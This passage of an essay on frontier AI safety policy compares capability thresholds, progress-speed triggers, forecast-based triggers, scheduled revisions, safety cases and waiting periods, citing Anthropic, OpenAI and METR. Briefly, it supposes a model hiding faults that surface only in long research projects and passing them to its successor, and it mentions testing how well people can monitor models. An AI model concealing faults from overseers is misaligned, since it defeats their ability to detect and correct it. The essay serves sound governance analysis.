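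That is reassuring only while those stages stay hard. There may also be several routes through a stage, and two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance that at least one works. Estimating these chances takes a panel of experts, and no panel has done it for the whole chain in a form that several companies accept.

Anthropic's trials with experts show how inconclusive the existing data are. The company had set a twofold improvement as its mark in advance. Claude Opus 4 raised scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 1.97-fold, but Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether the models were approaching the mark or the results were noise.

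AI research also has no history of harm, so Anterola and colleagues based their threshold on the speed of progress instead of expected harm. A developer would cross it when its models improved at least five times as fast as a baseline trend for at least three months. The baseline has to come from fixed years, because a steady acceleration would also raise a moving baseline, and progress might never look unusually fast.

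The test's threshold is five times the baseline rate of progress because that is OpenAI's figure and the least demanding one the three companies had in common. Over three months, a fivefold speedup produces the same extra progress as Anthropic's doubling does over a year, because four additional units of speed for three months equal one additional unit for twelve. In the test of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's rate of improvement was about 44 points a year on a combined benchmark index, compared with a baseline of 16. That is 2.7 times as fast, so the model did not cross the threshold.

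This test is easy for outsiders to run, but it is late by design. A developer moving at five times the usual pace makes 15 months of ordinary progress before the three months end. The score also measures gains a company made before it could use the new model, and that model may speed up the next round. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the threshold as a minimum that all companies should be willing to accept.

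### Acting on forecasts

A developer could base its threshold on time instead of ability, and act when it expects a danger to arrive within the time it needs to prepare safeguards. Anthropic's AI research threshold does this in part, since a developer can meet it on "expected" progress. Under a time-based threshold, when progress accelerates, the expected date moves closer and the developer must act earlier.

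Relying on forecasts replaces the problem of a changing speed with that of forecast error, and forecasts can change suddenly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks when AI might replace the best human AI researchers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the member who had expected this soonest used to give even odds that it would happen before 2029. On 10 November 2026, all the members forecast that it would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate, published five days earlier, that the pace at Anthropic had doubled.

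If a rule had required a company to start building safeguards when the group expected this event within two years, the company would have had no duty to act in the autumn of 2026 under the older forecast. The new forecast would have left it at most fourteen months, and perhaps only two, so safeguards that took a year to build might not have been ready in time.

Applied to a 7-month doubling time, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times gives a true doubling time between 2.3 and 5.4 months. A developer that wanted 12 months of warning would need a buffer of anywhere from 5-fold to 35-fold.

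Forecasts have still worked well over short periods, as the developers' accurate warnings in 2025 showed. A trigger based on a forecast is more reliable when safeguards take a few months to prepare than when they take years, but developers most need the warning when safeguards take years.

### Revising on a schedule

If no threshold stays right, a developer or legislature can keep changing it. OpenAI, for example, reviews its Frontier Governance Framework at least once every 12 months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, and also updates it if a model's abilities change materially. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to make policy "openly and repeatedly" and to strengthen rules as abilities grow. Some proposals would also change compute thresholds every year.

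Revising a threshold works only if reviewers notice that progress has sped up before models use up the buffer, and with yearly reviews they may not. In the model, suppose the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.5 just after a review, when the newest model is just below the 30-hour threshold. Models reach 100 hours six months later, and the next review is six months after that. Reviews every three months would catch the change while half the buffer remained. The extra clause about material changes helps only if someone decides in time that a change is material.

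Revising a serious policy also takes time. Anthropic published its rewrite a year after Karnofsky first pushed for it. In a year, time horizons would grow 3.3-fold or 11-fold at the two rates in the example. Karnofsky thinks revision should meet some resistance, though less than this rewrite met.

Making a threshold hard to change is useful because the people who revise it may want it higher. Anthropic removed its lower AI research level in a revision just as its models approached it. A scheduled review can correct a threshold that has become too late, but it can also make a threshold too late, because the schedule doesn't determine whether the threshold is raised or lowered.

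### A safety case for every model

A regulator or company could also stop looking for the right threshold and require a safety case for every new model. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers write them, and Anthropic's recommendations for the AI industry ask for something similar. Karnofsky compares the idea to drug approval, in which a company must show that its product is safe but can choose how.

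OpenAI moved in this direction in September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI can stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

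This removes two of the three premises. The developer does not need to know where danger begins or how fast models are improving, because it has to make the argument whatever the model's score. It also shifts the burden of late safeguards from the public, which carries the risk when a developer relies on a threshold, to the developer, which loses money if its model is delayed because it has to pass a review.

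Safety cases work only if a failed review stops the model. They also still involve a threshold, because reviewers have to decide how convincing an argument must be, and a company can relax that judgment more quietly than it can change a number. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. AI developers have to make the case for models more capable than any they have studied, without the decades of similar designs that aircraft makers can draw on.

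During the long period when a developer can prove neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous, requiring proof of safety would stop every model and requiring proof of danger would stop none. OpenAI also currently reviews its own models. Its safety staff know them best, but they work for the company that wants to release them.

OpenAI has since proposed that all leading companies share a combination of thresholds and safety cases. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary published on 1 December, describes limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew, and at each one developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. According to the summary, OpenAI did not specify the exact level or what would count as passing.

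OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model. It suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity is easy to compare between companies, but critics of compute thresholds have pointed out that it poorly predicts when a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill.

### A waiting period

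Anthropic has proposed a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next one. Like a safety case, the wait would apply to every new model and would not require anyone to identify the capability level at which models become dangerous. It would give staff time to study a model before it influences its successor, which matters most if the model has hidden faults that it could pass on. It would also slow the loop in which better models speed up research, whereas the other alternatives only react to the speed of progress.

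The idea assumes that serious faults show up during the wait. If a model behaves well in tests but badly in long research projects, its faults might go unnoticed, because the wait postpones the work that would reveal them. The wait also does little about misuse by outsiders, who might get access to the model in the meantime.

The length of the wait raises the same difficulty as the size of a buffer. If rivals do not wait and their models' time horizons double every 3.5 months, a company with a two-month wait would be doing its research with a model whose time horizon was about two-thirds as long as that of its rivals' newest model. With a 12-month wait, it would be about a tenth as long. A short wait leaves the company less far behind but gives it little time to find anything, and a long one is hard to keep up unless competitors accept it too.

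### Can one line both protect and persuade?

Karnofsky objects that no single threshold is both early enough to protect people and late enough to persuade governments, and this would remain a problem even if everyone knew the speed of progress. In the lead-time model, a cautious developer would act at 30 hours, because the harm might become possible at 100. A sceptical government might wait for 1,600 hours, the top of the range, or for an actual disaster. The two levels are more than 50-fold apart, which is 40 months of progress at the slow rate and 20 at the fast one. A threshold low enough to protect people looks like a false alarm to anyone who needs convincing, and by the time they are convinced, the danger may have begun.

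He has drawn two lessons from this. The first is that Anthropic's old policy tried to do too much at once, using the same thresholds to advise the world, assess risk publicly and motivate the company's own staff. The new policy separates these jobs. The second is that rigid promises are riskier than he once believed. A good promise makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later, but one based on a bad guess about the future makes it harder to do the right thing. He therefore prefers published goals and risk reports, which leave more room for judgment.

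Other industries already use more than one threshold. Koessler and colleagues describe how British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. An AI developer could likewise set an early threshold that triggers light duties, such as testing, monitoring and a report to the government, and a later one that triggers a halt. The developer could justify the early threshold without having to convince anyone that disaster was near.

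The second lesson does not follow so easily, because a developer can commit to a fixed rule for setting the threshold and let the threshold itself change. It could publish the lowest danger level it considers plausible, the time its safeguards need, and an outside estimate of the doubling time. It could then commit to recalculating the threshold from these inputs every three months. In the example, when the doubling time fell from 7 months to 4.3 months, the rule would have lowered the threshold from 30 hours to about 14. Outsiders could repeat the calculation and object to any of the inputs.

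Judgment alone gives outsiders much less to check. Koessler and colleagues argue that limits set in advance can prevent companies from deciding after the fact that a risk was acceptable. This also applies to a rule for moving a threshold. Lighter consequences may reduce the pressure that Anthropic's staff felt under the old policy, but they don't help outsiders tell whether a particular judgment was sound.

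A rule can show that a developer is already short of time. METR's revised test put Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. If time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, the best models would have reached about 37 hours a year later, above both the original threshold in the example and the recalculated one. Under the rule, the developer would no longer have had 12 months. That result is useful and need not trigger an automatic pause. The developer could be required to say publicly that it was short of time, and to choose between finishing its safeguards faster, restricting access and slowing down.

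The more serious objection is that the calculation looks more exact than it is. Anthropic abandoned its sixfold buffer because its tests could not support the number, and by May 2026 METR's time horizon test was also close to saturation, according to Anterola and colleagues. No developer has tried a buffer that moves by a published rule, so there is no record to compare with companies' judgments. But a published rule would make its weak inputs public, while a company's judgment relies on much the same guesses about danger and speed and may not state them.

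The rule would also need someone other than the developer to enforce it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 currently penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a common minimum. A developer that disliked the result of its rule could rewrite the rule.
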